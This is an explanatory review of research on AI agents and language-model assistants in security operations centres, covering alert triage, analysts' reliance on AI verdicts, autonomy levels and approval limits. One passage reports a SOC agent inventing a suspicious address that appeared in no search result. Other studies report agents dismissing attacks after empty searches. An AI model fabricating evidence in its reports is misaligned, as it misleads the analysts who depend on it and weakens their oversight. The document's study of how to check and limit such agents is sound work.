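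The software closed 64% of the alerts as false positives and escalated 15% as real threats. Its verdicts differed from the analysts' on about 415 alerts, but the announcement doesn't give the number of those that were attacks the software had closed. If all of them were, they would make up about 0.5% of the closures. Any attacks that both the software and the analysts missed would add to that share, because they count as agreement. It is also unclear whether analysts judged every alert and whether they saw the software's verdict first. In Bono's trial, 46% of analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict accepted it.

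The analysts in that trial who worked without the agent would judge 664 of the 1,000 emails in the running example correctly. A SOC that chose a product by how often it agreed with these analysts would therefore buy a program that copied all their verdicts, and was 66% accurate, over one that judged every email correctly but agreed with them only 66% of the time.

AACT's 1.36% has the same limitation because it measures departures from what analysts would have done, though customers' corrections provide some outside evidence. Measuring accuracy would require senior analysts to fully investigate the disagreements and a random sample of the cases on which software and analysts agreed.

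## A university security centre where analysts kept every decision

AACT closes most alerts without an analyst. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC, where researchers tried software that investigated alerts but left an analyst to close every one. The alerts were mainly about network traffic, such as a campus computer contacting a suspicious address, not phishing emails that people had reported. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about phishing, but it records which parts of the software's work analysts kept and which they replaced.

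### An agent that could search but not act

Two doctoral students joined the SOC as entry-level analysts, worked regular shifts and built an AI agent to take over the repetitive part of the job. Analysts spent much of their time copying values from one system into the next. They would check an outside address against threat feeds, search the logs for the campus machine that had contacted it, identify the device and then find its owner. The agent makes the same look-ups, using each result to choose the next one. It then drafts a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action.

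The agent had read-only access, so it could not close a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert), block an address or disable an account. A failed investigation therefore wasted time but changed nothing. The agent's language models ran inside the university's network, so names and internal addresses stayed there. Analysts could question the agent, ask it for more searches or rewrite its standing instructions before they filed their own report.

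For the last four months, the SOC's managers let analysts they considered experienced use the agent if they wished. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets in the analysis, which date from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

### Text, verdict and recommended action

Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report the analyst eventually filed.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which analysts kept it | Share |
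|---|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommended action | 74 | 69% |

The 91% is generous because it includes drafts that analysts used only in part. They used 35 drafts essentially word for word and only some of the text in another 63. In seven of those 63, they rewrote so much that the final report was little closer to the draft than one written from scratch. Even so, 59 of the 108 reports scored at least 95% on a measure of similarity to the draft.

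Analysts most readily delegated gathering evidence and writing it up. They could delegate this work without accepting the agent's conclusions. When they deleted the recommended action, the median similarity was still 94%, compared with 97% when they kept it.

The overall figure for verdicts hides large differences, which the paper's published counts make it possible to work out.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation kept |
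|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 20 |

Analysts kept every "benign" verdict, 73% of the "malicious" ones and 30% of the "uncertain" ones. If software had closed the 38 "benign" tickets alone, it would have removed 35% of the work without contradicting any analyst. This is the strongest case in the study for delegating a verdict, but with only 38 tickets, analysts might still overturn up to about 7.6% of such verdicts in the long run.

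The agent labelled seven tickets "malicious" that the analyst labelled "benign". The researchers considered only one of these a clear agent error. In that case, a campus computer had contacted a legitimate website that shows visitors their public network address. Password-stealing malware also uses such sites, and the alert linked to a page about one such program. The agent wrote its report as though that malware were on the computer. In four of the other cases, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analyst saw no reason to treat it as malicious. A SOC has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as malicious before it can score such verdicts.

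The 69% for recommended actions is inflated by the 38 "benign" drafts, which recommended nothing. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times (51%) and otherwise filed a report recommending no action. They never added an action the agent had not proposed. Some of the rejected recommendations may have been only to investigate further, but others would have blocked traffic or isolated a computer. On two tickets, the action was unnecessary because someone had already taken it.

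*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a case from a pilot of the same agent that shows why this matters. After an alert about a possible attack on a web server, the agent recommended isolating the server, based on the alert's wording and the sender's bad reputation. When asked to look at the request itself, the agent found that it was for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, which had set off the alert. The agent had read-only access, so correcting the mistake took only one extra question. An agent with the power to isolate machines could have taken the server offline. A later section discusses the limits practitioners place on autonomy because of this kind of risk.

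### The 40 "uncertain" verdicts

Of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single detection rule. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers tunnels that make a private computer reachable from the internet through a temporary address. Attackers sometimes use these tunnels to control infected machines, so the rule raises an alert whenever a campus device contacts an address that fits the tunnels' usual format. But students at this university run their own devices, and it is normal for them to set up tunnels. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no tool that could provide that information.

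The agent's doubt was reasonable given the evidence it had, but it lacked the local base rate, which can change the right decision even when all the other evidence is the same. Suppose one tunnel alert in 200 at a university comes from an attacker. Under the invented costs from the earlier section on thresholds, software should close these alerts because 0.5% is below the review band's lower edge of 2.3%. At a company whose staff have no reason to use tunnels, the figure might be one in ten, so an analyst should look at every alert.

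An "uncertain" verdict is therefore a poor substitute for an estimated probability. Escalating all 40 uncertain tickets would have given analysts two that they judged malicious and 12 that they could not settle either. They would also have had to answer the same question about tunnels at least 15 times. The agent did not learn from the answers analysts recorded in the closing reports, and analysts told it a local fact in conversation on only three of the 108 tickets.

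When the same doubt recurs, a SOC should find and record the missing fact so that software can apply it next time. If a standing instruction had settled those 15 tickets, and software had also closed the 38 "benign" ones, analysts would have had 55 tickets to read instead of 70.

Such an instruction needs evidence and limits. Fifteen harmless alerts in a row are consistent with an attack rate as high as 18%. It would take about 129 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.3%. The instruction should cover only the situation analysts have in mind, because a tunnel from a student's laptop may be ordinary when one from the payroll server is not. Analysts may not agree on the local facts. In one conversation, an analyst told the agent to change its report to recommend blocking the tunnel service. In another, an analyst told it that nothing ending in the university's domain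 was malicious. That may have been true for that ticket, but as a permanent rule it would protect any attacker who had taken over a university machine.

Some missing information is specific to a single case, so a standing instruction cannot supply it. On 12 tickets, the agent's tools failed to identify the device, its user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst supplied the information by hand. Software could pass these cases to an analyst along with a specific question, such as who was using a device at a given time, instead of a general warning that the verdict is uncertain.

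Software that checks reported emails may likewise lack context, such as whether a company really buys from a supplier or has just changed its document-signing service. Al Barwani and colleagues' test suggested that supplying some of this context can reduce false alarms. Asking an employee "were you expecting this invoice?" might settle other cases before an analyst has to read them.

### When missing evidence causes no doubt

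Escalating uncertain cases also fails if the software does not detect that it lacks evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five agent designs on 1,247 security alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. None of the alerts were reports of phishing. Each agent could search the surrounding logs and then had to dismiss the alert or escalate it. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

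Many of these misses followed searches that found nothing. The design most like the university's agent dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one search returned something. Across all five designs, 18% of the alerts that agents dismissed after empty searches were attacks, the same share as in the whole sample, so an empty search was no sign that an alert was harmless. The agents had no "uncertain" option, but they could have escalated these alerts and mostly did not.

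Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent that may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough. A separate AI reviewer challenges each proposed verdict, and another makes the final decision. This version missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five earlier designs. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers designed the agent after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two closely related detection rules.

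A SOC could apply the same principle by checking the record of look-ups as well as the verdict. Software would close a report only if the required look-ups had worked and had found positive evidence that the message was legitimate. A link's absence from threat feeds would not count, because a new phishing domain may not be in any feed yet.

### Why analysts wanted screenshots

The first version of the university's agent reported its look-up results as text. Analysts were unwilling to accept them even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating each look-up by hand, which removed most of the benefit. A language model can write an invented result that looks the same as a real one. On one tunnel alert, the agent named a suspicious address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

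The researchers added a browser that opens the web page behind each look-up and takes a screenshot. The language model handles only text, so it cannot create these images, and an analyst can use them to confirm a result at a glance. Analysts already attached such screenshots to their own reports, and reviewers expected to see them. On the 105 tickets after the change, analysts kept all of the agent's screenshots in 78 reports and some in another 17.

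Median similarity between draft and report was 50% before the change and 96.7% after it. But only three tickets came before the change, and one of their reports was at least 95% similar to its draft. If screenshots made no difference, three tickets picked at random from the 108 would include at most one report with that much similarity about 43% of the time. The comparison therefore does not establish that screenshots led analysts to reuse more of the draft.

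The rise in use is more persuasive. Analysts put 1.4% of the SOC's tickets through the agent in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four of the 15 weeks the researchers charted. The researchers noticed the change in attitude soon after the screenshots arrived, but analysts were also getting used to the agent and writing their own instructions for it. The researchers also revised the default report layout later, and different analysts worked in different weeks.

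The researchers' presence may also have helped. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, report a similar move from scepticism to regular use at a multinational company. They spent six months in its SOC developing language-model tools with the analysts, and attribute the change to that collaboration. Analysts might be less enthusiastic if their SOC bought a finished product.

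A screenshot proves what a source returned, but the agent can still misread how that result bears on the case. In the password-stealing malware case, the agent looked up the sample and would have found a genuine page describing it, but nothing on that page connected the malware to the campus computer. A screenshot also can't show that the agent skipped a search it should have made. For a reported email, an image of the page behind a link would help an analyst check a claim about a fake login form, but the analyst would still need to know whether the company uses that page.

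### Time saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three most frequent users 30–50% of their time per ticket. The baseline is the analysts' own estimates from interviews before they started using the agent, because nobody timed them working without it.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Estimated time without it | Analyst's view of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
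| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

The measured times include interruptions, so the work took less time than the table shows. But analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked simpler ones. A5's figures are the hardest to interpret. The agent can't save 10 minutes on a ticket that takes 8 minutes by hand, and if most of A5's tickets were routine, the agent may have made them take longer.

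The pilot had a measured baseline but covered only eight tickets. The agent's own developers handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent. Banstola and colleagues report a time saving of about 40%, though their times work out to 36%. The agent appeared to save 56% when the developers had already worked the ticket by hand, but only 4% when they used the agent first. Comparing only first attempts removes the effect of familiarity with the ticket and gives averages of about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent. That is a 37% saving, but it comes from comparing four tickets with four different ones.

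Even if the 30–50% saving is right, automatic closure can save much more. At 15 minutes each, analysts would need 250 hours to read the 1,000 reported emails in the running example. An agent that drafted every report would cut this to 125–175 hours. If software closed 880 of the emails, analysts would need only 30 hours to read the other 120, but nobody would read the 24 attacks among the closed emails. Having a person make every decision therefore takes several times as many analyst hours, and it improves protection only if analysts catch enough of those 24 attacks.

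### Whether analysts ask for evidence or decisions

Analysts at the university received a verdict with every draft, whether or not they wanted one. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), later published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examines what analysts request when they can ask a language model anything. The study covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

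In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, usually to find out what a command did. They asked for help with writing in another 22% and about code in 11%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts prefer evidence that helps them decide for themselves. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency whose researchers analysed the data, draws the same conclusion in its announcement.

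Another possible reason analysts asked for few verdicts is that GPT-4 had too little information to give useful ones. It had no access to the internet or to the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential information. The model could explain what a command did but could not find out whether a customer's administrator had good reason to run it.

An explanation can also influence a decision without giving a verdict. GPT-4's answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so an analyst who asked only what a command did might still conclude that it was malicious. The 4% counts only explicit requests for a decision, so the model's influence on decisions may have been greater.

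The university's agent could search internal systems, so its verdicts rested on more evidence. Analysts kept two-thirds of them, which suggests that they don't object to receiving a verdict alongside evidence. When they intervened, though, they most often demanded raw material such as logs or screenshots, which they did on six tickets. An analyst dictated the conclusion or the remedy on only one. Neither study compared analysts given evidence alone with analysts given evidence and a verdict, so neither can show which arrangement analysts prefer or which leads to better decisions.

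### No independent check of the closed tickets

The agent's users were volunteers who chose which tickets to give it, and they may have avoided alerts they expected it to handle badly. Even in its busiest week, about a third of the SOC's tickets did not go through the agent. Analysts might therefore keep a smaller share of its text, verdicts and recommendations on a random sample of alerts, or if they were less experienced.

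The larger gap is that no independent analysts reinvestigated the tickets, so Banstola and colleagues measured the agent's agreement with people who had seen its draft, not its accuracy. The researchers take the edits as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. The edits show that analysts noticed some mistakes, but not how many they missed, and many analysts in Bono's trial accepted a planted wrong verdict.

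Analysts changed 36 of the 108 verdicts, and 34 of those changes made the verdict less severe. The agent may have been too cautious, and the analysts may have corrected it with local knowledge. Alternatively, the analysts may have grown used to harmless alerts and dismissed some real attacks. The published records don't show which explanation is right. The most useful tickets to reinvestigate would be the 71 that analysts closed as benign, including the 33 where they overruled a more cautious verdict. A second team, working without the agent's draft or the first analyst's report, could review all 71 in about 18 hours at 15 minutes each.

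## How a language model's advice changes people's phishing judgements

The university's analysts had the agent's draft in front of them when they decided, so the study can't show how often the draft changed their minds. Measuring that requires a record of what people decide with and without the advice. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, made at CSIRO with 58 participants, none of them professional analysts. Of these, 34 judged emails for phishing and 24 judged network traffic, with a few people doing both.

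### Six emails and a chat assistant

The participants in the phishing study worked in computer science, other sciences, administration and the humanities, and most were highly educated. Tariq and colleagues treat them as typical email users, so the results apply more directly to employees or new trainees than to experienced SOC staff.

Each participant judged six emails, three of them phishing. They judged three emails alone and three with an assistant, and the researchers randomly chose which came first. The assistant was Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023, which could read the email's header and text. It gave a verdict only after the participant typed a question. The researchers told it to cite the exact parts of the email it relied on and to resist the participant's opinion, because in early trials it tended to agree with whatever people suggested.

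Tariq and colleagues measured reliance by comparing each participant's initial answer, the assistant's advice and the participant's final answer. They counted wrong answers that people corrected after good advice, right answers that people abandoned after bad advice, and wrong answers that people kept despite good advice.

### False alarms, misses and confidence

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
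| Assistant alone | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| People alone | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| People with the assistant | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Based on the unrounded figures, people alone probably caught 93 of 102 phishing emails and raised 35 false alarms, and with the assistant they probably caught 49 of 52 and raised 15. But 34 people judging three emails each make only 102 judgements, so the "alone" figures probably also include the initial answers on the assisted emails. If so, the assistant reduced the miss rate from 9% to 6% and the false-alarm rate from 34% to 30%.

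Tariq and colleagues call the phishing gains "modest but reliable", but these counts are too small to show that the gains are reliable. If we treat each judgement as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the false-alarm rate runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 11. The change in misses could also easily be due to chance.

The fall in false alarms is surprising, because the assistant's own scores imply that it wrongly flagged two of the three harmless emails. It did better in conversation with participants, where 79% of its 138 responses were right, 12% were inconclusive and 9% were wrong. Its answers may have depended on how people phrased their questions. A SOC therefore can't use a model's accuracy when tested alone to predict the effect of its advice.

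Participants in the experiment didn't rate their confidence in each verdict, so it doesn't show how advice affects that confidence. About 69% agreed that they felt very confident using the system, but this doesn't measure how sure they were about individual emails. *PiMRef* (2025), a phishing detection study with a small user test, did collect a confidence rating for every email. Such ratings are useful because they can help identify wrong answers. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, for both phishing and legitimate mail. If advice made people equally sure of their right and wrong answers, a SOC could no longer use an analyst's doubt to choose cases for a second look.

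### The intrusion detection results

The 24 participants in the other task were studying or researching cybersecurity but had no practical experience detecting intrusions. They judged two samples of network traffic alone and then two with GPT-4, which could run code and compare each sample with past data. Recall rose from 0.59 to 0.75 and precision from 0.73 to 0.78.

This gain is larger than the one for phishing, but everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to treat every sample as an intrusion until there was enough evidence that it was normal. The result is therefore weak evidence of how advice would affect phishing judgements.

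People also used the two assistants differently. About half of the questions about emails asked for a classification, while only one intrusion participant simply asked for one. Singh and colleagues found that professional analysts rarely asked for a verdict, so inexperience may be one reason the phishing participants asked so often.

### When people followed wrong advice

On the phishing emails, participants gave a wrong answer and then received good advice 22 times. They corrected their answer in 14 of those cases (64%) and kept it in the other eight. They also abandoned a right answer after bad advice three times.

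Participants using the assistant made 18 errors, of which three were misses and 15 were false alarms. Eight errors came from ignoring good advice and three from following bad advice. In the other seven, the participant apparently started with the wrong answer and the assistant was wrong or inconclusive. Presenting the advice more clearly might have prevented some of the first eight errors, but preventing the last seven would have required a better model or more evidence.

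*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines the rate of over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person's decision matches the advice. The three harmful changes don't give this rate, because Tariq and colleagues don't say how many emails came with wrong advice. But only about 12 of the assistant's responses were wrong, so three harmful changes may be a substantial share.

Corrections outnumbered harmful changes by 14 to three, but this also doesn't show that the advice was worth having, because some errors cost more than others. Under the invented costs used earlier, a missed attack costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 50. If all 14 corrections had prevented false alarms and all three harmful changes had let attacks through, the advice would have saved 700 and cost 3,000. This is unlikely here, because the assistant flagged every phishing email when tested alone, but it could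 happen with a tool that misses attacks.

Participants were more likely to follow advice that sounded definite. In a logistic regression, the odds of following the advice were about 4.8 times as high when the wording was definite. If people followed half of the hesitant answers, they would follow about 83% of the definite ones. However, the assistant may have sounded definite mainly when the signs were clear, when people would often have agreed with it anyway. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that assigns the wording at random.

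The evidence on tone, length and explanations is weaker still. Tariq and colleagues write that tone and explanation style influenced trust, but they did not vary either systematically. Nearly all responses (98%) referred to specific parts of the email, so there were almost no unexplained answers for comparison. One intrusion participant found the answers too long, and one phishing participant wanted comments on highlighted parts of the email instead of a detailed reply. These are preferences, and people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. Participants in the *PiMRef* test rated its explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. In *From Text to Trust*, adding a language model's analysis to an AI recommendation did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, whether people saw the analysis in stages or all at once.

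### What a handoff summary can omit

An analyst who receives a case from software may start with a summary instead of the original evidence. SOCs have good reason to automate these summaries. One practitioner told Thurner and colleagues that analysts spend significant time filling in report templates and summarising alerts.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents on whether language models could write good incident summaries alone and whether they could help analysts write them. These summaries are written at the end of an investigation to inform managers, auditors and lawyers. An analyst who has just investigated the incident can notice a missing fact, but an omission is much harder to spot in a handoff summary because its reader hasn't seen the evidence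 yet.

For example, a summary of the finance employee's email might accurately include that the sender passed authentication and that the link matched nothing in threat feeds, but omit that the software had failed to open the link. It might also omit that the employee had already typed in her password, which makes the case urgent whatever the verdict. The summary should therefore list failed checks and unanswered questions, and link to the original message.

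*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a benchmark for incident analysis, suggests how often such gaps might arise. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, answered 80.7% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 5 of 25 scenarios. Each scenario had about nine questions, so errors spread at random would give roughly this result. Newer models may do better, but a summary that combines many findings can still be mostly right but lack the fact that decides the case.

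A SOC could test whether summaries are a safe starting point by removing one decisive fact from some of them and randomly giving analysts either the full or the shortened version. It would then compare how many analysts open the original evidence, and how many reach the wrong verdict, between the two groups.

### Verdict before or after the analyst's judgement

Asking people to decide before they see the software's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as a way to reduce over-reliance. But Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) warn in *ContextBuddy* that delaying a recommendation can cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who distrust AI.

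*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a judge-advisor design, which is suitable for measuring both effects. Participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, see the AI's prediction and explanation, then decide and rate their confidence again. For phishing, a trial could randomly assign professional analysts to this sequence or to seeing the AI's verdict from the start. Both groups would judge the same emails, including some phishing emails deliberately labelled safe and some safe emails deliberately labelled phishing. The trial should compare the groups' final misses, false alarms and time, because analysts who see the verdict from the start give no independent initial answer.

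Such a trial would need many analysts. Suppose the group that sees the verdict from the start misses 46% of planted attacks, as in Bono's trial. If each analyst judged one planted attack, the trial would need about 140 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. Planting more attacks per analyst would reduce that number. If recording an initial answer took an extra minute per email, it would add two hours of work for the 120 flagged emails in the running example.

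### Confidence in numbers or words

According to research cited in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), people often find verbal expressions of uncertainty more natural than numbers, though numbers are usually less ambiguous and more precise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" consistently enough for these expressions to form a standard scale.

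That scale is probably too coarse for phishing triage. Messages with a 1% and a 5% chance of being phishing might both be rated "very unlikely", but with the invented costs, software should close the first and an analyst should read the second. A well-calibrated number would show the difference.

An experiment could compare the formats by attaching the same calibrated probabilities to the same emails and randomly showing them as a percentage, a phrase, or a frequency such as "5 in 100 similar emails were phishing". Some probabilities should fall inside the review band and others just outside it. A separate comparison could keep the probability fixed and vary only how definite the wording sounds, which would settle the question the CSIRO experiment left open.

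*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes, as future work, a related study with 25 students and 15 practitioners. It would test whether confidence displays improve triage when they reflect the harm each type of error causes. With so few practitioners, the study could detect only large effects in that group.

### Evidence for both verdicts

An interface could also leave out the verdict and present evidence for and against phishing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested this idea with 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others received different forms of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

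Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but recommendations changed how much evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from the ability to tell the two cases apart. With H as the share of real themes people recognise and F as the share of false ones they accept, the two measures are:

- ability to discriminate: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
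- threshold: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into its position on a normal curve. For phishing, a lower c means someone is more inclined to call an email malicious. Based on the counts from the CSIRO phishing task, d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.1, while c hardly changes (−0.47 to −0.52). The assistant may have helped people tell phishing from harmless mail without making them more suspicious, though the small sample makes this uncertain.

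In Benk and Miller's experiment, a plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. The difference between 0.09 and 0.19 is also small compared with the margin of error, so it is not certain that leaving out the recommendation helps. People also took longer with evidence alone, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

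Expertise in the task did not prevent the change in people's threshold. If the same is true of phishing, analysts using two different interfaces could be equally accurate but make quite different errors.

*ContextBuddy* gave 13 non-experts evidence for and against each type of network intrusion, without a recommended answer. Their accuracy rose by 21.1% and they took 24% less time when the tool suggested useful information once, at the start. But the tool also chose which information to show, so the study can't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of balanced evidence.

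A phishing experiment should give every group the same facts, including original material such as the screenshots that the university's analysts wanted. One group would see the facts with a verdict, another would see them sorted into evidence for and against phishing, and a third would see them in no particular order. The test should include convincing phishing emails, because a model might list a copied logo as evidence that an email is genuine.

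### Practice when routine cases disappear

About half of the CSIRO phishing participants used the assistant first and then judged three emails alone. Tariq and colleagues report that these participants kept improving and suggest that the assistant taught them something. But performance also rose in the group that started alone, and nobody judged all six emails without help, so practice could explain the improvement. The solo judgements also came within the same half-hour session. Only 15% of phishing participants said they had learned a significant amount.

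A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It followed 67 people who judged news items over a month and discussed them with a chatbot. Accuracy rose by 21% during the assisted sessions, but accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. Everyone used the chatbot, so boredom or other changes over the month could explain some of the fall. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask for help, and those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more often.

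Neither study tested what happens when software closes the routine cases without people seeing them. Analysts might lose their sense of what ordinary mail looks like, or they might improve because a larger share of their work involves real attacks. A trial could test this by randomly assigning analysts to two queues for three months. One queue would contain only flagged emails. The other would also contain a random sample of the emails the software had closed, such as the 88 a week suggested earlier, with its verdicts hidden.

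Both groups would judge new emails without help at the start, after one month and after three months. The test should include ordinary business mail and attacks that the software had missed, and experts should check the labels. Synthetic workplace emails, such as those in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, could supply extra cases. If only the first group got worse, the blind sample would be worth keeping for practice as well as for measuring misses.

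## Limits set by the consequence of the action

The harm caused by a wrong verdict depends on the action the SOC takes in response. If software wrongly classifies an email as malicious and quarantines it, somebody can restore it. If the software also disables the account that sent the email, a colleague may lose a day's work. A consequence criterion can therefore let software quarantine an email on its own but require an analyst's approval to disable the account.

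### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for dividing SOC work, adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the software does | What people do | Autonomy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything, by hand | About 0 |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and suggests actions | Decide on every action | 0.2–0.4 |
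| 2 | Prepares responses and carries out routine ones | Approve critical actions | 0.4–0.6 |
| 3 | Acts alone on defined tasks | Supervise, and handle uncertain or new cases | 0.7–0.8 |
| 4 | Runs the whole process | Audit it and set policy | 0.9–1.0 |

One example of Level 3 is software that finds phishing emails and removes them from mailboxes. In a Level 2 example, software prepares to isolate an infected machine but waits for an analyst if the target is a critical server or an account with special privileges. Whether an analyst is needed can therefore depend as much on the target as on the type of action.

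Three equations link autonomy (A), human involvement (H) and trust (T):

- A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)
- H = 1 − A
- T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

C is the complexity of the task and R is its risk (earlier, R stood for review cost). E measures how well the system explains itself, P is its past performance and U is its uncertainty. All five range from 0 to 1. The λs and αs are weights, and the αs add up to 1.

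Suppose both λs are 0.5 and a SOC rates disabling an account at 0.5 for complexity and 1 for risk. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.625, which falls in a gap between Levels 2 and 3. With trust at 0.9, it is 0.925, or Level 4. With trust at 1, autonomy is always 1, however risky the action. The equations therefore set no firm limit based on consequences, although Mohsin and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that people should keep control of critical decisions such as company-wide containment.

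A higher explanation score can also raise autonomy when the software is no more accurate. If the three αs are equal, raising the explanation score from 0.4 to 1 increases trust from 0.5 to 0.7. Autonomy for disabling an account then rises to 0.775, which is Level 3. A SOC could avoid both problems by setting a maximum autonomy level for each action that applies however high trust rises.

### CyberAlly in a simulated port

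Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models and fine-tuned for security work, which helped defenders in war games on a simulated maritime port. In one scenario, the attackers used a phishing email to office staff to take control of a computer, then moved to a workstation that controlled port machinery. CyberAlly classified the phishing emails as malicious, and analysts at first checked each verdict. As they came to trust it, they moved it from Level 1 to Level 2 for phishing, and to a supervised form of Level 3 for some low-risk tasks.

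The paper reports that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, typical investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. It does not describe a comparison team that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly, so practice or easier attacks could explain some of the improvement. It also gives no count of phishing emails, missed attacks or wrong actions, though it mentions that analysts reversed some unintended blocks. It gives no values of C, R or T for any decision, so the war games tested an assistant whose autonomy grew in stages but did not test the equations. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that real SOCs differ from the simulation in tools, workflows and data.

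### Five responses to a phishing email

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Response | Harm if wrong | Ease of reversal | Harm from waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a report | A live attack stays in mailboxes, and the employee may think it is safe | Easy, but nobody has a reason to reopen it | Low |
| Remove one message | One person misses a legitimate email | Easy from quarantine, hard after permanent deletion | Low if that person reported it |
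| Remove it from all mailboxes | Many people miss a legitimate email | As above, though a deadline may have passed | High if others have yet to open it |
| Block a domain | Almost none for an unknown site, severe for a service everyone uses | Easy, but lost work stays lost | High while people can still follow the link |
| Disable an account | One person cannot work, or a shared process stops | Usually quick | Very high if an attacker has the password |

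Mistakes in closing reports are the hardest to notice, even though closing a report seems the mildest response because it changes nothing in the mail system. An employee who is wrongly told that an email is safe has no reason to complain until the attacker has done some damage, whereas one whose account stops working will call the help desk within minutes. Waiting for approval does little harm, but analysts have too many closures to approve each one, so checking a blind random sample is more practical.

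Most of the benefit of removing a reported phishing email comes from removing its other copies, since the person who reported it has already recognised the danger. At the logistics company, people without a warning fell for about 8% of simulated phishing emails. At that rate, an average real campaign of about 114 emails would deceive about nine people. If a quarter of them acted while the SOC waited an hour for approval, the delay would lead to about two stolen passwords or infected computers.

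The harm from blocking a domain depends almost entirely on which domain it is. Blocking a site registered yesterday to imitate a bank would affect few people. But if an attacker has put a fake login page on a popular file-sharing service, blocking the whole domain would cut off everyone who uses it. One SOC manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed cited the blocking of a legitimate partner's domain as an example of a wrong automatic response that disrupts business. A SOC could let software block new, unknown domains and require approval for any that its staff have regularly used.

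### A stolen password and an hour's wait

Suppose the finance employee from the first section types her password into the fake page, becomes suspicious and reports the email. An analyst can look at the case an hour from now. The SOC can disable her account now and let the analyst review that decision, or leave the account open until the analyst approves disabling it.

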